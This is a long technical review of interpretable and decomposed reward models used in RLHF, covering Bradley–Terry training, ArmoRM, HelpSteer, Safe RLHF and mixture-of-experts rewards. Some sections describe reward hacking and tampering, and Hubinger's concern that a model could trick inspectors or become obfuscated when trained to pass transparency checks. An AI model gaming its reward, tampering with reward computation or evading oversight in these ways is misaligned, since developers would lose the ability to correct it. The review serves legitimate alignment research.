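# Interpretable and Decomposed Reward Models for Training Language Models

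## Reward models and the 2020 proposal to inspect them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers train a network to do the scoring because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and a network can learn to predict those choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

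A typical reward model returns a single score with no explanation. In an interpretable reward model, a person can trace the score to something readable. A decomposed reward model builds the score from parts, such as one rating for correctness and another for length. People want such models because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well, so a hidden flaw in the score becomes a flaw in the chatbot.

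### From preference pairs to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline on which much later work built. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

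The reward model starts out as a language model too. The team removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest language model in the project had 175 billion. They had found that training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

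To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard one from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, turns this into

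$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.3 and the other 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$, so the model predicts a 75% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer.

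Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. If the labeller chose the answer that scored 2.3, the loss on this pair is about 0.29. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is about 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order, with a gradient on the scores three times as large as in the first case.

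The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would imply the same 75%. Because this leaves the zero point undefined, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The resulting reward model predicts human preferences only roughly, even before anyone optimises against it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers and tested on a fifth predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

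### Training the policy, and reward hacking

The language model now becomes what reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy (older papers speak of an agent). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its training objective in the simplest form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

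The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ and receives the score $r(x,y)$. The objective subtracts a penalty for the policy's drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the language model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 20 times more likely under the policy has a penalty of about 0.3, which reduces a score of 2.3 to 2.0.

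The penalty is there because a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. It is a blunt remedy because it limits how far the policy moves without any information about which errors the reward model has.

In reward hacking, a policy exploits such errors to raise its measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what its developers wanted the reward to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the memory that holds the score. A more readable reward model helps mainly with gaming, since preventing tampering is largely a matter of secure software and hardware.

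In an Atari experiment, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score rose over time while the actual game score collapsed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found a similar pattern in text. Optimising against the reward model produced better summaries at first, but with enough optimisation the reward model's score became anti-correlated with human preference.

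### Why one number hides the cause

A developer who sees scores rise while quality falls knows that something is wrong with the reward model, but the score is little help in finding out what. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with a known weakness. Reward models often favour long answers regardless of quality, and policies trained on them become wordy. In the paper's hypothetical example, 40% of a high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who could see this split would suspect a bias and, if able to adjust the split, could make the score depend on helpfulness alone.

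Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, such percentages make most sense for the gap between two answers. With the 40/60 split, helpfulness contributes 0.44 of the earlier gap of 1.1, and length contributes 0.66. Without the length part, the implied chance that a labeller prefers the first answer drops from 75% to 61%. These figures are made up, and real networks may not simply add the contributions of different features, but the example shows how much of an apparently confident preference can come from an irrelevant feature.

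The loss is 0.29 whether the gap of 1.1 comes entirely from helpfulness or entirely from length, so it does not prevent the network from relying on length. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more complete, a network that has learned to count words will get many labels right. It fails once a policy starts writing long answers that are not more complete, and by then the training pairs no longer resemble the answers the reward model has to score.

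Ouyang and colleagues collected some of the missing information when they evaluated their models. Contractors marked separately whether an answer invented facts, satisfied a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice. But the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

### The agenda of 2018

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had already argued that a separate reward model should make an AI system easier to understand. Their research agenda divides the problem of getting an agent to follow a user's intentions into learning what to achieve (the reward model) and how to achieve it (the policy). They wrote, "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for."

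Much depends on that condition, which the authors had a reason to think could be met. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce one, and inferred that the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. This inference is plausible but may not hold, because a network may represent a task that people find easy to judge in a form they cannot read. The authors listed interpretability as one of five ways to establish trust, along with design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees, and conceded that deep networks were mostly black boxes.

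They also thought that natural language might make a reward model much more interpretable, but that its internal representations would probably not match short phrases unless trained to. That training would have to avoid producing rationalisations, which would be readable but misleading. Even with a sound reward model, an agent may fail to learn the behaviour that the reward favours, a problem they call the reward-result gap.

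In the basic reward-modelling loop, the user trains the reward model by commenting on what the agent does, while the reward model trains the agent. If the agent discovers a loophole, new feedback can close it, provided that the loophole shows up in the agent's behaviour and the user notices it.

### Hubinger's addition

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven approaches. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that the descriptions are his own versions, which the people behind each approach might not endorse. The proposal that concerns reward models, "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools", extends this loop by inspecting the reward model.

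The 2020 proposal begins by training an agent and a reward model together in a single problem, domain or environment. A person gives feedback on the agent's behavior, the feedback refines the reward model, and the agent pursues the refined reward. This is the loop of Leike and colleagues, restricted to one domain.

The developers then add a detector for inputs unlike those in training, and train the agent to halt when the detector flags one. This is meant to keep the agent in situations like those it was trained on, since a network may generalise in perverse ways outside them.

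Next, the person uses transparency tools, meaning any methods that let people see what a network computes, to give additional feedback on the reward model's internal behaviour. In the length example, ordinary feedback would mark down a wordy answer after the agent had written it. With Hubinger's addition, the person could find inside the reward model that length raises the score and object to that directly, perhaps before any agent had exploited it.

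Finally, the person inspects the agent in the same way. Developers who find something wrong inside a model can throw it away and start over. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot, and credits the idea to the researcher Chris Olah.

Hubinger didn't specify which tools would do the job or how a person's objection would change the network's weights, but he did specify that the feedback can enter training directly. He wanted this because it would be better to prevent deception from developing than to look for it afterwards. He writes that the tools in another proposal, where people inspect a model only after training, would probably fail against a model that was actively trying to trick them. However, training on an inspection has its own risk. In the blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he notes about a related scheme that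 a model optimised to pass a check may become obfuscated, meaning that it passes without having the property the check was supposed to verify.

### His own doubts

Hubinger did not present the proposal as a solution. His main worry about oversight is that the overseer "gets no help from the model". In several of the other proposals, the overseer can consult a copy of the AI system while examining it, so the overseer's abilities grow with the system's. Here a human has only the tools, so the approach depends on whether that person can prevent deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in both the reward model and the agent.

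He also asks whether the reward model will "itself develop optimization". A reward model is supposed only to evaluate answers, but a sufficiently capable one might in principle run its own search and choose scores for the effects they would have. One remedy he suggests is to verify that the reward model performs no optimisation and that the agent is myopic, meaning that it does not plan for effects beyond the current step (or episode). Per-step myopia, the stricter kind, could require a myopic reward and so rule out many tasks, while per-episode myopia may be considerably harder to verify.

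He declines to predict whether the learned reward would end up correct. That depends on how good the person's feedback is, how well the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, and whether the agent can fool the person into believing that it is doing well. He is also unsure whether reward modelling will prove the most efficient way to train systems on poorly defined tasks, though he sees a major advantage in people only having to judge behaviour, not demonstrate it. The proposal is also narrow by design, and a method that produces specialised systems may lose out if economic demand is for general ones.

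### What standard training kept

Ouyang and colleagues dropped the narrowness and trained on a broad mixture of requests, from brainstorming to summarising. They kept the reward model and a looser version of joint training, in which developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model on them. Most of the team's comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They used a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, instead of an agent that halts on unfamiliar inputs. Their three steps (imitation, reward model, optimisation) do not include inspecting the reward model's internals. They judged the reward model by how well it predicted labellers' choices.

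Lambert describes the same basic sequence in the September 2026 version of his book, again without an inspection step. He adds that RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. They still use learned reward models for preferences that are hard to quantify, where wrong scores are also hardest to spot.

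### Five questions

Hubinger did not list tests for whether someone had carried out his proposal. The five questions below are an interpretation of it, not his wording. They cover the reward model, but not the halting rule or the inspection of the agent.

1. Can a person read what raised the score? Feedback on internal behaviour presupposes that there is something to look at. It might be the output of an attribute head, which rates one named quality, or a feature that a sparse autoencoder has picked out of the network's activations.

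2. Is that reading faithful? A faithful explanation names what actually caused the score. A reward model could display a high rating for helpfulness while length did the work, and a person who trusted the display would correct the wrong thing. This is the worry about rationalisations from 2018.

3. Can the reward be corrected through it? Hubinger wanted the person's feedback to change the reward model. A tool that only reports a bias still allows developers to discard the model, which is the mulligan, but it leaves the repair to some other method.

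4. Does it hold up when a policy is trained against it? The answers that a policy writes late in training differ from those on which anyone tested the reward model. An explanation that was accurate on ordinary answers may fail on them, and a correction may simply move the policy on to the next loophole.

5. Can it rule out that the reward model itself pursues a goal? This asks for much more than the other four. To show that length raises the score, a person has to find one cause. To show that a network performs no optimisation of its own, a person has to account for everything in it that could matter, including whatever the tools leave unexplained.

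## Separate scores for named attributes

The most direct way to make a reward model interpretable is to train it on ratings of named qualities. People rate each answer for correctness, verbosity and so on, and the network learns to predict each rating with a separate output, called an attribute head. A formula then combines these outputs into the single reward used in training. Developers can read the individual scores and change the formula.

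### Ratings in place of choices

Preference pairs do not contain such ratings, so someone has to collect them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA released *HelpSteer*, a set of 37,120 answers that about 200 contractors rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. These are overall helpfulness, correctness (all the pertinent facts and no errors), coherence (consistency and clarity), complexity (intellectual depth) and verbosity (amount of detail). The contractors rated each answer on its own rather than ranking it against others.

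For the successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated every answer, and quality control threw out about half of all annotations. That left 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. To build a reward model from them, the team put a linear layer with five outputs on top of a language model and trained it to minimise the squared error between outputs and ratings. For reinforcement learning they combined three of the five scores:

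$$\text{reward} = 0.65\,r_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{correctness}} + 0.45\,r_{\text{coherence}}.$$

Complexity and verbosity got no weight. The team chose these weights because they best separated good from bad answers on prompts from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, so a high RewardBench score is not independent evidence that the weights are right.

Another advantage of ratings over pairs is that a predicted rating of 4 is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt. Bradley–Terry scores have no defined zero point, so the zero can differ from prompt to prompt, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

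### How ArmoRM computes its score

The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), by Wang and colleagues, whose example of a score made up of 40% helpfulness and 60% length appeared in the previous section. They are a different group from NVIDIA's. They started from an existing reward model, which four of the five authors had helped train from Meta's Llama-3 8B with the Bradley–Terry loss. They removed its scoring layer and froze the rest, called the backbone. The backbone takes a prompt $x$ joined to an answer $y$, written $x \oplus y$, and produces a vector $f(x \oplus y)$ of 4,096 numbers.

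Each attribute head is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training picks the weights $w$ that bring the predictions closest to the ratings $r$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| w^{\top} f(x \oplus y) - r \big\|_2^2 .$$

Because the backbone is frozen, fitting the heads is ordinary linear regression, which the team ran on a CPU. They fitted ArmoRM's 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. Near-duplicate attributes have separate heads. For example, HelpSteer's "correctness" is separate from the "truthfulness" of UltraFeedback, another dataset, because contractors rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second, following different instructions.

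The team found that most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose answers. They corrected each score $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head's score:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}\big(r'_i,\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big) = 0 .$$

With the usual (Pearson) correlation, the right penalty would be $\lambda_i = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})/\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})$, the slope of a line fitted to predict the head's score from verbosity. The team instead used Spearman's rank correlation, which serves the same purpose but has no such formula, and computed it on answers from UltraFeedback.

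A gating network $g$ then sets the weight of each corrected score. The team argued that fixed weights are too rigid, since safety should dominate when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly matters when someone wants help with mathematics. The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. It reads the backbone's vector for the prompt alone, without the answer, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

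$$R(x,y) = g\big(f(x)\big)^{\top} r'(x,y).$$

Nobody rated what the weights should be, so the gate learns them from preference pairs. With the backbone and heads frozen, training minimises a Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The factor $\beta$ is also learned and is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which uses the same letter. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rarely differ by more than 1, so without $\beta$ the model could rarely predict a choice with more than $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ confidence.

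### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has heads for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and its gate gives helpfulness and correctness a weight of 0.5 each.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average of helpfulness and correctness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Helpfulness minus 0.4 × verbosity | 0.58 | 0.53 |
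| Correctness minus 0.1 × verbosity | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Reward (average of the corrected scores) | 0.675 | 0.55 |

Before the correction the answers tie, and their order would depend on the gate's weights, with B first if helpfulness had more weight and A first if correctness did. After the correction A is ahead on both scores, so no non-negative weights can put B first. With $\beta = 10$, the gap of 0.125 implies a 78% chance that a labeller prefers A.

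A developer can trace that entire gap to the verbosity penalty, because B's advantage in helpfulness cancels A's in correctness. If the prompt had asked for a thorough explanation, the developer might decide the penalty was wrong here and reduce it.

### Benchmark results

Each RewardBench prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and a model's score is essentially the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly. In 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. A 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 89.3. (NVIDIA's paper lists ArmoRM at 90.8 because it leaves out a category that counts at half weight in the scores above.) Most of ArmoRM's improvement over the backbone came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and from harder chat questions, where it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. Accuracy on easy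 chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%.

These figures show that a decomposed model can be at least as accurate as an opaque one. They are weaker evidence that the decomposition caused the improvement. ArmoRM's heads learned from about 585,000 rated answers and its gate from about a million preference pairs, including mathematics and code data that could explain much of the gain in reasoning. The published comparison also doesn't include a version of ArmoRM without the gate or one without the verbosity penalty.

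RewardBench has since become too easy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test in which a model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top score among more than 100 models was 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a single score. The table of top performers lists 21 models, the lowest of which scored 72.5. It includes two models with attribute heads, QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7) and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (73.9), but not ArmoRM. Models with attribute heads were thus still competitive in 2025, but no longer near the top.

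A reward model's benchmark rank does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, regardless of the reward model's score.

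### Other ways to divide the reward

ArmoRM's scores all apply to the whole answer. Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues, 2023) also divides the reward by position in the text. For long answers to questions, it uses three reward models, whose criteria Wang, Dong and colleagues summarise as relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance model scores short segments, the factuality model scores sentences, and the completeness model scores the full answer. The policy receives each score at the end of the text it covers. If the third sentence of an answer is false, the penalty is applied at the end of that sentence, rather than being folded into one low total that doesn't show which part was at fault.

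Whenever an algorithm adds up weighted scores, a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. This is a problem if one of the attributes is safety, because a very helpful answer can then earn a high reward despite being harmful. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues (2023), therefore trains a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ for harm, and treats the cost as a limit:

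$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d .$$

The algorithm subtracts the cost, scaled by a multiplier that rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls once it is below. Because this limit applies to the average over answers, a policy can meet it and still produce some harmful ones. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports that Dai and colleagues got poorer results on both helpfulness and harmlessness when they trained one reward model on the two together than when they trained separate models.

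ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), separates only length from everything else. Its two heads share a network and together learn to predict the labellers' choices. Training pushes one head to correlate with the answer's length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other one. ODIN uses the actual length during training, whereas ArmoRM removes verbosity after its heads are trained, using its own estimate of verbosity.

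Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that correcting for length alone does not prevent reward hacking. They tested ODIN on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data and used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Choosing the best of several sampled answers by ODIN's score improved quality modestly, but training a policy on that score with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, made quality worse. The evidence is limited because the test used a small model of 2 billion parameters and did not measure quality directly.

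Compositional preference models, which Go and colleagues proposed in 2023, need no trained heads. The developer lists features and prompts a general-purpose language model to rate every answer on each one. Logistic regression on preference pairs then assigns each feature a fixed weight. A person needs to read the list of weights only once, whereas ArmoRM's weights change with every prompt. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also obtains ratings by prompting, using a definition of the attribute and a few rated examples. It looks for the answer whose ratings are closest to a target profile, which can differ between users, rather than applying a single set of weights. The language model's judgement remains opaque in both methods, as it does in rewards built from written criteria.

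### When the named scores do not make the reward

Several models learn scores for named attributes but compute the reward from something else. Quan's DMoERM sends each prompt to one of five task-specific models, each with one expert per capability. The role-play model has six experts, including one for empathy and one for conversational sense. Each expert turns its internal vector $z_i$ into a named score $r_i = \sigma(w_i z_i + b_i)$. In the last stage of training, Quan removes the layers that produce these scores and computes the final reward by feeding the vectors into a new two-layer network, in the belief that this makes correlations between the capabilities easier to learn.

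This improved accuracy. On role-play, agreement with human preferences rose from 56% before the experts were added to as much as 68% afterwards. A developer could bring the named scores back for display, but the final network can use the quantities they describe in other ways, so a low empathy score would not show that the reward was low because of poor empathy.

One version of Zhang and colleagues' model has the same property. They attach a Bradley–Terry head and a set of attribute heads to one network and train them together by adding the two losses. In one comparison, attribute heads trained alone on HelpSteer2 scored 66.0 on RewardBench, while those trained jointly with a Bradley–Terry head scored 79.9. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM on the four main categories (both scored 90.4 in their table). Its attribute heads were trained on about 20,000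 rated answers, compared with 585,000 for ArmoRM's.

The developers can also ignore the attribute heads at the end and use only the Bradley–Terry score $r_s$ as the reward. To explain why this worked about as well, they prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score $r_m$ satisfies

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

If $c$ is positive, a high reward guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The assumptions also allow $c = 0$, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The bound does not apply to any single attribute, so it does little to explain why an answer scored well. An answer with low correctness can still reach the minimum average through high scores on other attributes, and because HelpSteer2's attributes include verbosity, being wordy raises an answer's average.

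Newer systems still use separate heads, often for specialised purposes. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trains a language model to ask good research questions, using a reward model that attaches one head per criterion to a frozen language model. The heads are small transformer networks that read the last 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of the output. The developers found that these worked better than a simpler kind of head, but they also move more of the computation into a part that nobody can read directly. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, describes a design in which heads for helpfulness and harmlessness feed a final head that computes the reward. When it compared designs, training against a single-head reward model left the policy performing far worse than before training. The paper attributes this to the reward model's failure to learn a meaningful signal, so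 the result may reflect one failed training run more than a general weakness of single scores.

### What a head's name guarantees

ArmoRM has an important advantage over these hybrids because its named scores make up the reward. In the worked example, correctness contributed exactly 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.385 to A's total. This breakdown is faithful to the final sum by construction, but it doesn't show whether the score labelled "correctness" measures correctness.

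Each head is named after the ratings it was trained to predict. Regression finds the combination of the backbone's 4,096 numbers that best predicts those ratings. If answers rated as correct also tended to sound confident, the head named "correctness" may respond partly to confidence. The backbone makes this more likely because its features come from a model trained on preference pairs, and such training allows shortcuts.

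The ratings themselves also overlap. These are the correlations with overall helpfulness in NVIDIA's two datasets:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues reported that the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its unrounded correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525), so the other three add about 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness share 89% of their variance. The difference between an answer's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points on the scale from 0 to 4, and part of that will be noise.

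Some of this overlap is real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But two heads trained on such similar ratings will give similar scores, so moving weight from one to the other will seldom change which answer scores higher. NVIDIA's formula weights helpfulness at 0.65 and correctness at 0.8, but a developer can learn little from those weights about which of the two matters more. Separating them would require training data with many answers that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect.

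Attributes that overlap less can be harder to rate consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the HelpSteer2 annotators reached 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. In a small study of creative writing by Quan, by contrast, three annotators agreed more often about single capabilities than about which text was better overall. The material may explain the difference, because nearly all the HelpSteer2 answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which left annotators little to agree on beyond chance.

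ArmoRM's verbosity penalty guarantees zero correlation between a head's adjusted score and verbosity only on the UltraFeedback answers used to set it. On answers where a head's score does not already rise with verbosity, subtracting the same penalty would create a bias towards short answers. Human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, for example, barely rise with verbosity. A score with zero correlation can also still depend on length, for instance by peaking at medium length. Finally, the penalty depends on the verbosity head's prediction, so a policy could escape it by padding answers in a way that does not raise that prediction.

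Four of ArmoRM's 19 heads predict overall scores from four different datasets, such as UltraFeedback, rather than scores for specific qualities. The gate learns from preference pairs, and nothing in its loss discourages it from relying on these four heads. If it did so for some prompt, the developer would learn that the answer was rated good overall, but not which qualities raised its score.

A developer can see that the gate gave safety a weight of 0.6 on some prompt, but not what in the prompt caused this. An unusual phrasing might shift the weights for no good reason. The gate's input also doesn't include the answer, so the weights stay the same even when the answer to a harmless question is dangerous.

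Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined the layers of ArmoRM's backbone, below the heads. The heads take as input a vector that is the sum of contributions from 64 components, two in each of 32 layers. Nadaf ranked these components by how much each adds to the score, and again by causal importance, measured by replacing a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.027, so the components that add most to the score are not reliably the ones it depends on. This result is based on one pair of answers for each of three qualities, and for such analyses the software by default averages the 19 heads and ignores the gate.

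Some evidence also favoured ArmoRM. The components that contributed most varied more between helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity pairs in ArmoRM than in a comparable single-score model, as we would expect if ArmoRM's heads had learned partly distinct qualities.

A developer who distrusts one of ArmoRM's heads can reduce its weight, change its penalty or remove it, which is not possible with an ordinary reward model. These changes do not repair a head that measures the wrong thing, and they cannot adjust for a quality that has no head. In Nadaf's tests, ArmoRM preferred confidently worded answers, though on only two pairs. None of the 19 heads is named for confidence, so any such preference would have to come through other heads, perhaps those for helpfulness or correctness. Adding a head for confidence would require new ratings, and the expense of collecting ratings is one reason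 some researchers try to learn the components from preference pairs alone.

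## Components learned without attribute labels

Preference pairs may already contain much of the information that attribute ratings would make explicit. A labeller who picks the funnier of two answers leaves a different pattern in the data from one who picks the more accurate answer. Several methods are designed to recover such patterns as separate scores. These scores come without names, so a person has to work out what each one measures.

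### Directions in which answers differ

The simplest method needs almost no training. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 preference pairs and computed the difference between a frozen backbone's vectors for the two answers, $z = \phi(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a scoring head, $r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. A backbone with 2,048-dimensional vectors yields 2,048 heads. To adapt to a new user, the team weights each head by how well it predicts a few of that user's choices.

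Some heads matched recognisable qualities. On a 2-billion-parameter backbone, one head picked the right answer in 96% of pairs about humour and 80% of pairs about user-friendliness, compared with 69% and 51% for a single head trained in the ordinary way. These scores overstate how good it is, because it was the best of 100 heads on both tests. With five labelled examples per quality, the weighted heads averaged 90.0%, against 71.4% for the single head. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of that gain came from having many directions to choose from. On an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the principal components had a clearer advantage, with 93.1% compared with 87.5% for the better kind of random direction and 84.4% for the single head.

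Random directions may do so well because the components, apart from a small effect of centring the data, reflect how answers differ and not which answer people preferred. The analysis uses the average of $zz^{\top}$, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged. Luo and colleagues point out that the sign of each direction is arbitrary, and they did not examine the heads one by one.

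### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts reward model learns its components from the preference labels themselves. It combines $K$ scoring heads, called experts, in the same way as ArmoRM, with a gating network (here called a router) that sets each expert's weight $\pi_k(x)$ from the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

ArmoRM's heads, however, learn from ratings. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train the experts and the router together on preference pairs. They assume that each choice comes from one of $K$ hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function, and minimise

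$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Because the mixture loss sums over experts inside the logarithm, the experts' scores can differ to some extent. Suppose two experts have equal weight and their score differences on a pair are 2 and −3, so the first correctly favours the chosen answer and the second strongly favours the rejected one. A Bradley–Terry loss on the averaged score would push both experts towards the chosen answer with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 on each score difference. With the mixture loss, the magnitude is 0.11 for the first expert and 0.05 for the second. The first expert already gives the chosen answer a high probability, so the loss does little to change the second expert's scores.

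Shen and colleagues prove that a single reward function has an unavoidable error when the population is such a mixture, and that the error grows with the disagreement between groups. For example, if half the labellers prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time and the other half prefer the longer one 90% of the time, a single reward can do no better than predict 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A model given each labeller's group would have a loss of 0.33. A router given only the prompt lacks that information, so the mixture model helps here only if something indicates who is asking or what they want.

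MiCRo therefore has a second stage, in which the router also receives context, such as an instruction to be creative. For each labelled example, an algorithm called Hedge multiplies every expert's weight by $e^{-\text{loss}/\tau}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights change more. With $\tau = 0.5$, two experts that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.7 end up with weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The router then learns to output the new weights from the prompt and the context.

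With 50 such examples per attribute, MiCRo averaged 82.2% on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two criteria that favour opposite answers. A single head scored 65.9% and ArmoRM 84.0%. Although MiCRo never saw attribute labels in the first stage, its training pairs made the task easier than ordinary preference data would, because they contained clean disagreements between attributes. Shen and colleagues built the pairs from datasets with attribute labels by picking a winner separately on each attribute, mixing all the pairs and leaving out those on which every attribute agreed.

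### Why the experts come out alike

The mixture loss does not require the experts to differ. If they all give the same scores, every set of routing weights produces the same reward, so training does not teach the router to send prompts to one expert over another. The experts then receive similar training signals and stay similar.

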